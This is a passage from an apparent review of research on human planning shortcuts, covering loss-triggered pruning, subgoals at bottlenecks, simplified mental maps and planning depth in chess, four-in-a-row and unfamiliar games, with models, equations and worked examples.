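Suppose σ is 50 points and each expansion deducts 1 point. If a branch trails by 20 points, the expected improvement is about 11.5 points, so the planner should keep expanding it. If it trails by 100, the expected improvement is about 0.4 points, so the planner should drop it. A large loss puts a branch far behind, so the planner will often stop there, even though the algorithm has no special rule for losses. It would also drop a branch that was equally far behind because an alternative was unusually good.

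Two of the 2012 findings fit this account poorly. A loss of 70 leaves a branch less far behind than a loss of 140, so a planner who calculates should look beyond the smaller loss more often, but Huys and colleagues found no sign of that. They also tried a model that assigned a learned value, rather than zero, to the part of the tree beyond the stopping point, as the algorithm of Sezener and colleagues does, but it did not explain the choices better. Neither finding rules out a rougher weighing of the benefits and drawbacks of looking further. Later experiments, in which people must click to reveal each payoff, allow a direct comparison between human pruning and an optimal policy.

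### Brain imaging

In *The Neural Basis of Aversive Pavlovian Guidance during Planning*, Lally, Huys and colleagues (2017) scanned healthy volunteers doing an adapted version of the task. When pruning influenced a plan, activity rose in the subgenual cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that researchers have linked to depression. This pattern differed from those seen when people planned in general or valued outcomes. In people who pruned more, the insula and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex also responded differently to actual large losses.

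In his 2015 talk *Bonsai trees in the brain*, Jonathan Roiser, a member of the research group, said that every participant in the scanning study planned worse when the best sequence required accepting a large loss. This supports the idea that the effect is widespread.

The scans give some evidence that pruning involves more than ordinary planning, but they don't establish that it is a reflex. A deliberate decision to stop at a loss could also produce its own pattern of activity, and many different mental processes can activate the same brain region.

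### Depression, anxiety and addiction

The 2012 experiment grew out of a theory about serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. In 2008 Peter Dayan and Quentin Huys proposed that serotonin helps inhibit trains of thought that lead towards punishment. If serotonin falls, people should prune less, dwell on more bad outcomes and become more pessimistic about their prospects. The theory predicts unusually strong pruning in people prone to depression and unusually weak pruning during a depressive episode.

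Huys and colleagues found some support for the first prediction. Among their healthy volunteers, those with more symptoms on a depression questionnaire were more likely to stop after a large loss, though not more likely to stop in general. All the scores were low, and it is unclear whether mild symptoms in a healthy person indicate a risk of depression. Pruning was not significantly related to neuroticism, a personality trait that is an established risk factor for depression. A 2015 follow-up study by the same group did not reproduce the link with depression scores.

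The most direct test of the second prediction was the 2022 study by Faulkner and colleagues, which compared 30 unmedicated depressed people with 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned to about the same extent. The data were roughly 3.7 times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, which counts as moderate evidence of no difference. Among the depressed participants, pruning was unrelated to anxiety or to the severity of depression. However, their depression was only mild or intermediate, and the study was too small to detect subtle effects. The large loss was also 140 for everyone, so the results do not show how depressed people behave when pruning leads to a worse outcome.

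The evidence on serotonin itself is just as inconclusive. Roiser also reported on people who had taken a single dose of MDMA (ecstasy), which is thought to deplete serotonin over the following days. Large losses disrupted their planning less then, as the theory predicts, but the modelling could not confirm that they were pruning less.

The evidence on anxiety is also mixed. Lally and colleagues found that pruning was related to mild anxiety in their healthy volunteers. Lavalley, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, found that it was not related to general anxiety or depression. They also had participants do the task once while breathing through a mask that made inhaling harder. The mask raised anxiety but did not increase pruning. In participants with methamphetamine use disorder, pruning was stronger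 without the mask.

That study did find that the 40 people with methamphetamine use disorder pruned more than the 49 healthy participants, by about 0.8 standard deviations. The two groups were equally likely to stop when no large loss was involved. Because the large loss was 70 and the large gain 140, pruning could lower a participant's total, and people who pruned more earned fewer points. Participants had to remember the payoffs, and those with the disorder remembered them less well, but the difference in pruning remained after the researchers accounted for memory.

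Healthy participants in this study stopped after a large loss with an average probability of about 0.36, compared with about 0.6 in Faulkner and colleagues' study, where the large loss was 140. The difference could mean that people prune less when they lose more by pruning, contrary to the reflex account. However, this comparison is much weaker than the one within the 2012 experiment, where only the size of the loss differed, because Lavalley and colleagues also used shorter sequences, hid the payoffs and limited planning to nine seconds.

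### Pruning unlikely outcomes

People also prune branches for reasons unrelated to losses. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) had 57 young adults and 50 adults aged 65 to 75 play a game in which they flew a spaceship between six planets, gaining or losing fuel over three moves. One action always led to the neighbouring planet. The other, a jump, had a 90% chance of reaching its target in some rounds and a 50% chance in others. When it missed, the ship landed on one of the two planets beside the target.

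A full plan considers four possible outcomes at each step, one for the safe action and three for the jump, which makes 4³ = 64 branches over three steps. A planner who assumes that every jump will hit its target considers only 2³ = 8. In simulations, this simplification did not reduce performance when jumps were 90% reliable, and it achieved 89% of the best possible performance when they were 50% reliable.

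Models with this kind of pruning explained people's choices better than models that considered every outcome. The two age groups did not differ in this respect, but older adults planned about 1.5 steps ahead and younger adults about 2.2. The best-fitting model also included a tendency to undervalue jumps because their results were uncertain. This tendency was much stronger in the older group, and it made planning less effective without saving any work.

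Here the shortcut removes seven-eighths of the branches while making plans little or no worse, so it looks much more like a good use of limited effort than stopping at a loss of 70 does. But people pruned in the same way whether jumps were 90% or 50% reliable, even though pruning made their plans worse at 50% and not at 90%. Sass and colleagues think that people may have judged the shortcut worthwhile anyway, but they point out that making this judgement could itself take considerable effort. Alternatively, a low probability may trigger pruning automatically, much as a large loss may. They propose testing this with an experiment in which ignoring unlikely outcomes makes plans much worse, to see whether people then stop ignoring them.

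## Subgoals, stored action sequences and simplified representations

Besides pruning a decision tree, people can split it into several shorter ones, or skip the search and repeat a sequence they worked out earlier. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally et al., 2015), a follow-up to the 2012 pruning experiment by the same group, found that people do both. It used the same six boxes and asked participants for sequences of three to five moves, without telling them how to plan. Three of the moves between boxes lost 70 points, one earned 140, and the others brought small gains or losses.

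### Short trees and stored answers

A full tree of five moves contains 62 future states. Someone who plans three moves, and then two more from wherever those lead, considers only 14 + 6 = 20 states, but chooses the first three moves without regard to what they make possible later.

Splitting can be detected in people's choices because it sometimes leads to a lower total. A planner that splits a sequence after the third move prefers the start with the highest total over three moves, even if another start leads to a higher total over five. A model that splits the sequence in one place therefore predicts different choices from a model that splits it elsewhere or not at all, and researchers can compare how well the models fit. In *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time*, a commentary on the experiment, Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015) report that participants mostly split sequences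 right after the gain of 140.

One example starts from box 5 with five moves to make. The best sequence brings −70, +140, −70, −70 and +140, for a total of 70 points. Participants most often chose the second-best sequence, which earned 60. It took a longer way to the large gain and avoided the loss at the start, so it was ahead when the first piece ended. Stopping the search at a large loss would also have steered people away from the best sequence, so we can't tell from this example alone which shortcut was responsible. The choice does count against a simple impulse to grab the biggest reward, because an impulsive person would have taken the shortest way to it.

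The other habit is memoization, a term from computing for storing the result of a calculation and looking it up the next time. Memoization makes people more likely to choose a sequence they have used before, beyond what its payoff would justify. Repetition alone is poor evidence of it, because someone who plans afresh each time will often arrive at the same answer. Huys and colleagues found that people who faced the same boxes and payoffs came to reuse different sequences, depending on their early experience with the task. When no useful stored sequence began at the current box, people's choices and reaction times suggested that they moved on by one box and tried to plan from there.

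Huys and colleagues concluded that the subgoals achieved a "nearly maximal reduction" in the computation needed to work out what each choice was worth. Daniel and colleagues explain that the splits minimized computation while still allowing people to choose the best option. Planning each of the five moves separately would involve the fewest states, only ten, but a person who did that would never accept a loss to reach a gain.

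The same people were much less efficient within each piece. They combined partial searches with greedy single moves, and they stopped exploring a sequence when they reached a large loss, even when this lowered their score. Splitting the problem efficiently may also have been unusually easy here, because the gain of 140 was an obvious place to end a piece. Daniel and colleagues doubt that people would necessarily split a problem so well without such a cue.

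### Planning in jumps

An action chunk is a stored sequence of actions that someone can use as a single unit to reach a subgoal. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (Botvinick and Weinstein, 2014) analyses how much a planner gains from such chunks. It uses a framework from machine learning in which a multi-step action, called an option, has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when to stop. The planner may also have a summary of the option's results. For buying cinema tickets online, the summary might give a 95% chance of getting tickets, a 3% chance that the film is sold out and a 2% chance that the website hangs, along with how long each outcome takes. The planner can then consider these outcomes without imagining each click.

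Botvinick and Weinstein give an example in which the goal is seven steps away. One option covers the first four steps and another covers the last three, so the planner makes two decisions instead of seven. They also simulated planners finding a route through four connected rooms. Options for reaching the doorways greatly reduced planning time, and summaries of where each option ended reduced it further.

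They then gave the simulated planners unreliable memory, with a 10% chance at each imagined step of losing their place and ending that run-through. At this rate, the chance of imagining seven steps without a lapse is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, and the chance of imagining two is 81%. In the simulation, the ability to jump could determine whether a planner succeeded or failed outright. A computer with reliable memory would still save time by planning in jumps, but a person who keeps losing their place may be unable to plan at all without them.

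However, not every subgoal helps. In a similar simulation, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014, *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*) had a program learn its way through four rooms by trial and error. Compared with having no stored routes, the program learned much faster with stored routes to the doorways and much more slowly with stored routes into certain corners.

### A town with one bridge

A doorway is a bottleneck, a state that connects two otherwise separate parts of a problem. Solway and colleagues tested whether people recognize bottlenecks by teaching them the layout of a town with ten locations, each next to exactly three others. In one layout that fits this description, a bridge joins locations E and F. On one side, E is next to C and D, C and D are each next to both A and B, and A and B are next to each other. The other side has the same arrangement, with F next to G and H, G and H each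 next to both I and J, and I and J next to each other.

The shortest way from A to J takes five steps, for example through C, E, F and G. Suppose a planner traces every sequence of up to five moves, including those that double back. There are three choices at each step, so it considers 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 future states. With E as a subgoal, it considers 3 + 9 = 12 states to get from A to E and 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 to get from E to J, a total of 51.

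| Subgoal on the way from A to J | Steps in the route | Future states considered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 363 |
| E, at the bridge | 5 | 51 |
| B, next to the start | 6 | 366 |

The subgoal at the bridge cuts the search to a seventh without lengthening the route. The subgoal at B adds a step and saves nothing, because J is still five steps from B.

These numbers depend on how the planner searches. A planner that keeps a list of the locations it has reached, and never considers one twice, needs to reach at most nine locations to find J from A. If it first searches for E and then starts a new search from there, it may reach 4 + 9 = 13. In this small town, then, the bridge is a useful subgoal only if the planner can't keep such a list. Otherwise, using it wastes a little effort.

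In an open grid with no bottleneck, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) found a similar dependence, reported in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. A subgoal halfway along the route helped two systematic methods, breadth-first search and iterative deepening. Breadth-first search, the method with the list, explores all states one step away, then all states two steps away, and so on. Iterative deepening follows one line at a time to a fixed depth, then restarts with a greater depth, so it repeats a lot of work but has to remember only the current line. Correa and colleagues compare it to the way chess players search. The subgoal hindered a planner that wandered at random, because a random walk will often reach the goal without passing through the subgoal.

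In Solway and colleagues' experiment, 40 participants learned only which of a town's ten locations were next to each other and never saw a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could reach from anywhere in the town while making deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, they made the two bottleneck locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. All ten locations had the same number of neighbours, so participants couldn't simply have picked the one with the most.

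The bus stop might have prompted people to look for a central place, so two further experiments left it out and used another town with a bottleneck. When ten participants had to name the locations on a shortest route in any order, they tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 participants judged whether a given location was on the shortest route, and their correct answers were faster when the location was the bottleneck.

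The last experiment used the Tower of Hanoi. The best division of the puzzle has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk, which is also the disk that means-ends analysis deals with first. Thirty-five participants received problems with two equally short solutions. One solution crossed one boundary between regions, and the other crossed two. Seventeen participants chose the one-boundary solution more often, and seven chose the two-boundary solution more often. This suggests a preference for crossing fewer boundaries, but many participants did not show it.

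### Three definitions of a good subgoal

Bottlenecks look like sensible places to divide a problem, and Solway and colleagues wanted to say exactly why. They imagine a planner that will face many tasks in the same environment. It has some subroutines, which are stored routes to subgoals, and otherwise fills in its policies at random. The best set of subroutines is the one that gives the highest probability of hitting on the optimal solutions to all the tasks. That probability is

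P = Πᵢ 1 / (nᵢ^aᵢ · dᵢ^bᵢ)

where i runs over the moves in those solutions. dᵢ is the number of ordinary moves available at that point, and nᵢ is the same number plus the subroutines on offer. The exponent aᵢ is 1 if the move calls for a new decision at the top level and 0 otherwise, while bᵢ is 1 if the move settles a new step inside a subroutine.

If a task includes a stretch of four moves, with three possible moves at each point, a planner without subroutines has one chance in 3⁴ = 81 of getting the stretch right. If two subroutines are available and one covers the stretch, the planner must first pick it from five options (three moves and two subroutines) and then get its four steps right, which lowers the chance to one in 405. But if a second task uses the same stretch, the planner only has to repeat the choice among five. The chance of getting both tasks right is then one in 2,025, compared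 with one in 81² = 6,561 without subroutines. On this account, a subroutine helps only if it is reused. Solway and colleagues prove that the best set of subroutines also minimizes the geometric mean of the number of attempts needed to find a solution and gives the shortest description of the optimal behaviour.

Correa and colleagues include the cost of search directly. For a planner at state s that aims for subgoal z with a given search method, they define

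R(s, z) = E[ −(length of the plan) − (running time of the search) ]

The value of a whole trip to goal g then follows from a version of Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over z of [ R(s, z) + V(z) ], with V(g) = 0

Here z can be any of the available subgoals or g itself, so the planner can ignore the subgoals. The best set of subgoals has the highest average V over all the trips the planner may have to make. If considering a state takes one unit of time and each step subtracts one point, the trip from A to J scores −5 − 363 = −368 without a subgoal and −5 − 51 = −56 with E as a subgoal.

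Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, treat the matter as one of inference. In their model, people assume that the environment has a hidden division into clusters of states and ask which division H best explains what they have seen:

P(H | layout, tasks, rewards) ∝ P(layout, tasks, rewards | H) · P(H)

The model assumes that states in the same cluster tend to be more densely connected and to have similar rewards, and that most tasks start and finish within one cluster. A planner that has found the clusters can plan a route between them first and leave the details of each cluster until it gets there. For a billion states arranged in nine levels of clusters, Tomov and colleagues estimate that working out the first few moves would take about 10 + 9 = 19 units of effort, compared with a billion for a search that ignores the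 clusters.

All three accounts favour the bridge in the ten-location town, so experiments like the bus stop one can't decide between them. The accounts disagree about less tidy cases. A subgoal that a person will use only once can be worthwhile in Correa and colleagues' account but not in Solway and colleagues'. Correa and colleagues' account is also the only one in which the best subgoals depend on the search method. Rewards provide another test, because Tomov and colleagues' model is likely to group two neighbouring locations with similar rewards even if this doesn't shorten a route.

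Tomov and colleagues ran eight experiments, most of them on the effects of tasks and rewards. Practising tasks led people to form clusters even where the layout suggested none, and these clusters could help or hinder them on new tasks. Both results held when participants could see the whole layout, so people had not simply misremembered which locations were connected. Rewards also produced clusters, which affected the routes people planned. The other two definitions also depend on which tasks a person expects, so the effect of practised tasks is less decisive than the effect of rewards, which is harder to explain with those definitions.

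Correa and colleagues compared the accounts on a much wider range of layouts. They computed predictions for 11,117 graphs and tested 806 people on 30 of them, drawn at random from the 1,676 that suited the experiment. Their account explained people's responses better than the two earlier ones, which supports the idea that people choose subgoals to save search. But a simple rule of thumb did better still. It picks the locations with the highest betweenness centrality, meaning those on the largest share of shortest paths. Correa and colleagues see the rule as an approximation to their optimum that takes less computation. That is plausible because the two often agree, but the rule's better fit means that the exact trade-off between steps and search time is not the best available description of what people do.

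### Finding subgoals without computing them

People probably don't compute the optimum. To find the best division of their ten-location town, Solway and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising candidates. Each generation contained 2,000 candidates, and they ran the search 1,000 times from different starting points, which is far more work than planning any single delivery. They say they don't think people calculate their formula, and suggest that people may discover bottlenecks just by learning to predict which location comes next.

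Tomov and colleagues similarly separate fast planning, which has to fit into working memory, from slow discovery of clusters, which can draw on years of experience. People may therefore bring clusters to a new problem that they learned somewhere else. According to *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, a large study of virtual navigation found that people did better in mazes with the same general structure as the place where they grew up.

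### Leaving obstacles off the map

Jumping to a subgoal also reduces what a planner has to keep track of. Botvinick and Weinstein point out that a step-by-step simulation of cooking pasta has to record whether the tap is running and whether the water is boiling. Someone planning an evening who just assumes the pasta will be cooked can ignore both.

Mark Ho and colleagues developed a theory of what people leave out, which they published in 2022 under the name value-guided construal. A construal is the simplified version of a problem on which someone plans. They score a construal c as

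V(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

where π_c is the plan that looks best on the simplified map, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real environment, and C(c) is the cost of keeping the map in mind, which grows with the number of things on it.

In a hypothetical maze, a person loses one point for each step taken and one for each obstacle kept in mind. One wall blocks the direct route, and a person who forgets it will waste six steps, so keeping it in mind gains five points overall. Another wall, in a far corner, doesn't affect any sensible route, so remembering it only loses a point.

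Ho and colleagues had people navigate mazes full of obstacles and then asked how aware they had been of each one. They also tested people's memory of where the obstacles had been. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until the participant moved the mouse over them, which gave a measure of attention during planning. People were more aware of the obstacles that the model included, remembered them better and inspected them more. *A space of goals* summarizes the work as showing that people plan by building a simplified mental representation of the task.

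Ho and colleagues designed some mazes to test the alternative explanation that people simply remember the walls they walk past. In these mazes, a distant obstacle could determine the best route, and a nearby one could make no difference to it. An obstacle's relevance to the plan still helped to predict whether people remembered it.

The theory has the same gap as the theories of subgoals. Ten obstacles allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different simplified maps, and comparing the plans from all of them would take much more effort than planning once with every obstacle included. So V(c) may describe which map people end up with, but they can't be choosing that map by calculating V(c) for every possible one.

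*A space of goals* connects simplified maps with subgoals through "aiming off", a technique that mountaineers use in poor visibility. The walker deliberately heads for a point to one side of the destination. To find a hut beside a stream, for instance, a walker may aim well to the left of the hut, reach the stream and turn right. The route is longer than a direct line, but the walker doesn't need a precise bearing and knows which way to turn.

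### Detours and habits

Aiming off is a useful detour, but the same shortcuts should also lead people into wasteful ones. Suppose the ten-location town acquires a lane straight from A to J. Someone who still thinks of the town as two halves joined by a bridge will walk five steps instead of one. Tomov and colleagues derive this error from their method, which plans between clusters first and so never searches a connection missing from the high-level map. They compare the error to preferring a central location over an unfamiliar shortcut.

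A familiar subgoal can also make a short trip longer. A and D are neighbours, but a person who routinely heads for the bridge first would go from A to E and back to D, which takes three steps instead of one. Correa and colleagues' model would not take this detour, since it can always head straight for the goal. If people regularly took it, that would count against the idea that they weigh each use of a subgoal, but not against the idea that the subgoal was worth learning.

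Stored sequences lead to errors of a different kind, because people repeat a sequence that worked before instead of working out what the current problem requires. Abraham Luchins gave the classic demonstration in 1942. He asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars, in a series of problems that all required the same formula: fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. He then gave them a problem with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. Most people who had practised the formula used it again (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), while people without the practice saw that 23 − 3 was enough.

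Here the habit led to a little extra pouring. It can do more harm when circumstances change partway through, because people carry out a well-learned chunk quickly and without checking the situation between steps. A commuter who follows the usual route to a closed station does so because they didn't think about the closure, not because they misjudged its importance.

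## How far ahead people look: four-in-a-row, chess and new games

The commuter who takes the usual route to a closed station relies on experience instead of looking ahead. In chess, experience might help a player look further ahead. Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about whether masters search deeper than other players or only start from better moves. If people plan further ahead with practice, a short planning depth can't be a fixed property of the human mind.

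### Do chess masters search deeper?

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed chess players prepared positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. In 1946 he proposed that strong players build a decision tree by iterative deepening, restarting the search at a greater depth each time. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reports that his think-aloud experiment showed no differences between stronger and weaker players. When he instead asked players to memorize positions and set them up again, the stronger players placed more pieces correctly.

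In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon added scrambled positions to the memory test. Players reconstructed legal positions better than scrambled ones, and Chase and Simon suggested that players remember a position as a set of chunks, meaning small, familiar patterns of pieces rather than stored sequences of actions. On this view, a master recognizes good moves that a weaker player has to search for.

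Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić (2025), in *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, think De Groot most likely found no difference in depth because he used a single, relatively simple position, which would give a master little reason to look further than anyone else. Studies with other positions found that better players search deeper, and in one of them a grandmaster looked up to 40 plies ahead. Averages are much lower. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* that top players looked ahead between 3.6 and 5.4 moves on average in classical studies, although another study put the average for grandmasters at 13.8.

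In experiments that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, researchers also tried to disrupt search while leaving recognition intact, by making players choose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards. Both conditions affected experts more than novices, which suggests that experts depend on search. Other studies found no difference in search between experts and novices. One compromise is that deeper search turns novices into experts, and better pattern recognition then turns experts into grandmasters.

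The two explanations may be compatible. Campitelli and his co-authors describe a theory in which looking ahead is repeated pattern recognition. The player imagines a move and recognizes patterns in the resulting position, which suggest the next move to imagine. If so, better recognition would also make each step of search easier.

### A model of four-in-a-row

Chess has so many subtle features that nobody has built a model that accurately predicts individual players' moves. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so people can't search it exhaustively.

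Their model of a player starts with a heuristic value function, which estimates how good a position is by counting patterns. The patterns are two adjacent pieces with room to make four, two separated pieces with room to make four, three pieces with the fourth square empty, and a completed four. The value of position s is

V(s) = w₀ · centre(s) + c_B · Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(s, black) − c_W · Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(s, white) + noise

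Here fᵢ counts how often pattern i occurs, wᵢ is its weight, and centre(s) measures whose pieces are closer to the middle. The factor c equals a constant C for the player about to move and 1 for the opponent, since a threat is worth more to a player who can act on it immediately. High values favour black.

Suppose black has two adjacent pairs, and white has one adjacent pair and one separated pair. An adjacent pair counts 1, a separated pair counts 0.5, C is 1.5, and the centre and the noise are ignored. If black is to move, the position is worth 1.5 × 2 − 1.5 = 1.5 to black. If white is to move, it is worth 2 − 1.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, so the same pieces slightly favour white.

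The model then chooses a move for black as follows:

1. Overlook some patterns. Each pattern on the board has a probability δ of dropping out of all the calculations for this move.
2. Go to the end of the current best line, which is the sequence in which both players always take the move that looks best so far.
3. Expand that position by evaluating every legal move from it.
4. Prune every move that is worse than the best one by more than a threshold θ.
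5. Pass the new values back up the tree, on the assumption that black picks the highest value and white the lowest.
6. Stop with probability γ and play the move that now looks best. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Suppose black has two candidate moves, with estimated values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model expands the first, and one of white's replies lowers its value to 0.3. The second move now has the higher value, so the model expands it next. This method, called best-first search, follows promising lines a long way and leaves others after a step or two.

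The pruning rule differs from the reflex that Huys and colleagues proposed because it compares a move with the best alternative and does not treat losses specially. It can still cause blunders, because the model prunes before it checks whether a move has won the game. If the model overlooks a completed four, it may discard the winning move. Van Opheusden and his co-authors regard such mistakes as human-like. The model also occasionally makes a completely random move.

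With a stopping probability of γ, the search runs for about 1/γ rounds on average. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, note that the depth of the tree varies roughly with the logarithm of γ. Each doubling of the amount of search therefore adds about the same small amount of depth, as expected in a tree that grows exponentially.

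### From moves to planning depth

Researchers can't observe how far ahead a player searches, so they infer it from the player's moves. Van Opheusden and his co-authors fitted a model to each person by finding the parameter values that made that person's moves most probable. They then had the fitted model play from a fixed set of positions and measured the length of its best line when the search stopped. The line includes the opponent's replies, so its length is in plies. Holton and colleagues used the same procedure, running each person's fitted model ten times on 5,482 positions and averaging the results. A planning depth of five therefore describes a simulated player that chooses moves much as the person does.

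The estimated depth for most people fell between 4 and 6, which is more than earlier studies had found and more than participants reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Noise adds up along each line, so the model's plan is definite for only the first few moves and loose after that. The model also stops searching at random, so it often continues after its choice has settled, whereas people are better at knowing when to stop. When the researchers added a rule that ends the search once the decision is unlikely to change, the estimated depth fell. The size of the drop depends on the rule's threshold, which cannot be inferred from the moves alone.

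The absolute depth is therefore uncertain, but other evidence supports the kind of search the model describes. In games between 40 people, the model correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves it had not been fitted to (a random guess on an empty board is right one time in 36). It also roughly predicted how long people would take over a move, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a smaller experiment, the squares the model visited during its search correlated at 0.54 with where ten players looked. This correlation depended partly on lines that occasionally reached seven moves deep. Thirty observers who knew the game could tell the model's play from human play only 55.4% of the time.

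### Practice and time pressure

In the learning experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in all, and they overlooked fewer patterns. They also moved faster in later sessions, so the extra depth did not come from spending more time on each move. The weights they gave to different patterns did not improve.

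These players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Van Opheusden and his co-authors attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking less of what was on the board. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth increased by a little under one ply over 100 games. These users' pattern weights did improve, perhaps because they started out worse than those of the laboratory players.

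A memory test suggests why people search deeper with practice. Nineteen people who had taken part in the learning experiment and nineteen newcomers saw board positions for ten seconds each and then rebuilt them. The practised group was better specifically at reproducing the patterns that the model uses to evaluate a position. If players recognise these patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and search deeper. Recognition and search would then improve together, much as the theory of repeated pattern recognition implies for chess.

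The results of the time-pressure experiment were harder to interpret. Thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, and their estimated depth rose with the time allowed, as expected if the estimate measures how much people compute. But they did not play any better with more time. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit, which cancelled the benefit of searching deeper. It is odd that people would miss more when they had more time. The fitting procedure might have overestimated how deeply they searched, and then overestimated their oversights to account for the lack of improvement. However, the researchers' checks indicated that they could recover planning depth reliably from moves.

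Holton and colleagues found that ten people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, planned less far ahead and made more oversights than people without such damage. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few patients, but its direction is expected, since damage to this region often disrupts planning in everyday life.

### Playing a game for the first time

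People rarely get to practise a decision for five sessions. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied over 1,000 people facing unfamiliar games. The researchers made 121 variants of games like tic-tac-toe, with different boards, numbers of moves per turn and winning conditions, including some where whoever completed a line lost.

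Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one step ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's own goal and how much it blocks the opponent, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely to be chosen. It uses general rules that anyone could work out from the instructions. Collins and her co-authors compared it with an Expert Gamer, which searches about five steps deep with a more refined value function, and a Random Gamer, which picks any legal move.

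In the main test of play, 302 people played each other at 40 of the new games and tic-tac-toe, playing each game they were assigned once. Across 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer predicted their choices best. Based on average log-likelihood, it assigned the moves people made about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability expected from random choice. It was the best single explanation of play in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well on tic-tac-toe, which people already knew, and on some of the games in which completing a line loses.

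Another 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and, without playing, judged how likely a draw was and who would win otherwise. The Intuitive Gamer can make these judgements by simulating a few games against itself. Its results explained 81% of the variation in people's judgements across games, about as much as the noise in the data allows, compared with 65% for the Expert Gamer and 47% for the Random Gamer. The model best matched how much people disagreed with one another when it simulated about five to seven games per person.

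These simulated games usually run to the end, so a person judging a new game may look dozens of moves ahead, but along only a few lines and comparing alternatives no more than one step deep at each turn. This differs from planning depth in four-in-a-row, where the player compares the replies along the way. People also seem to use these simulations to judge how much thinking will help in a game. The model's advantage over a random player, together with the length and balance of its simulated games, predicted which games another 246 people expected to be fun.

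### How both findings can be true

Van Opheusden and colleagues had also tried a one-step version of their model, setting γ to 1 so that it stopped after evaluating the immediately available moves. They concluded that a search tree was essential for predicting their participants' moves. Collins and colleagues point out that researchers had tested the deeper models only on experts or on people who had already played a game many times. The obvious way to reconcile these findings is that people start with a shallow search and deepen it as evaluating positions becomes easier.

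Practice probably doesn't explain the whole difference, however. In the learning experiment, estimated depth was already about five ply in the first session. At a quarter of a ply per session, growing from one ply to five would take sixteen sessions. Depth may grow very quickly over the first few games, which the estimates wouldn't show because each one covers a whole session. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, because a different stopping rule lowers the four-in-a-row estimates.

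Board size also matters. Many of the new games used a 10 × 10 board, which allows 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways to play the first two moves, compared with 36 × 35 = 1,260 in four-in-a-row. The Intuitive Gamer predicted early and middle play best, but towards the end of a game, versions that looked further ahead did about as well. By then fewer squares are left to consider, and people may also care more about getting the move right. Both explanations would fit a player who searches further when doing so takes less work or brings more benefit.

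The comparison with the Expert Gamer also mixes two differences, since that model both searches deeper and has a better value function. When Collins and her co-authors varied the components separately in the study of judgements before play, adding depth alone made the fit worse. To settle how search depth develops with experience, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first game to their hundredth and fit the same family of models throughout.

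### What determines where people stop

A planner who stops before the end still needs some estimate of what lies beyond. In four-in-a-row, the pattern count supplies it. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people use values they have learned from past rewards, as the algorithm of Sezener and colleagues does. If a person foresees the rewards r₀, r₁ and so on over k steps and stops at state s′, the value of an action is

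Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ · Q_habit(s′, a′)

In this equation, γ is the discount factor, not a stopping probability. When k = 0, the person acts purely from habit (model-free control), and when k is large enough, they plan everything (model-based control). Artificial systems often combine search and learned values in the same way.

To find k, the researchers used a task with two choices in a row. Each choice usually led to one state (probability 0.7) and sometimes to another (0.3). After the second choice, the participant arrived at one of four final states, only one of which contained a reward. The reward stayed in place for about five rounds and then moved. After a rewarded round, different depths of planning recommend different first choices:

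| Transitions in the rewarded round | Plan both steps (k = 2) | Plan one step, then use habit (k = 1) | Habit only (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner aims for the final state that held the reward, while someone who plans one step aims only for the intermediate state before it, because that state has gained habitual value. The pruning models of Huys and colleagues, which ignore everything beyond the stopping point, predict that a person who stops after one step will have no preference, since the first step never brings a reward.

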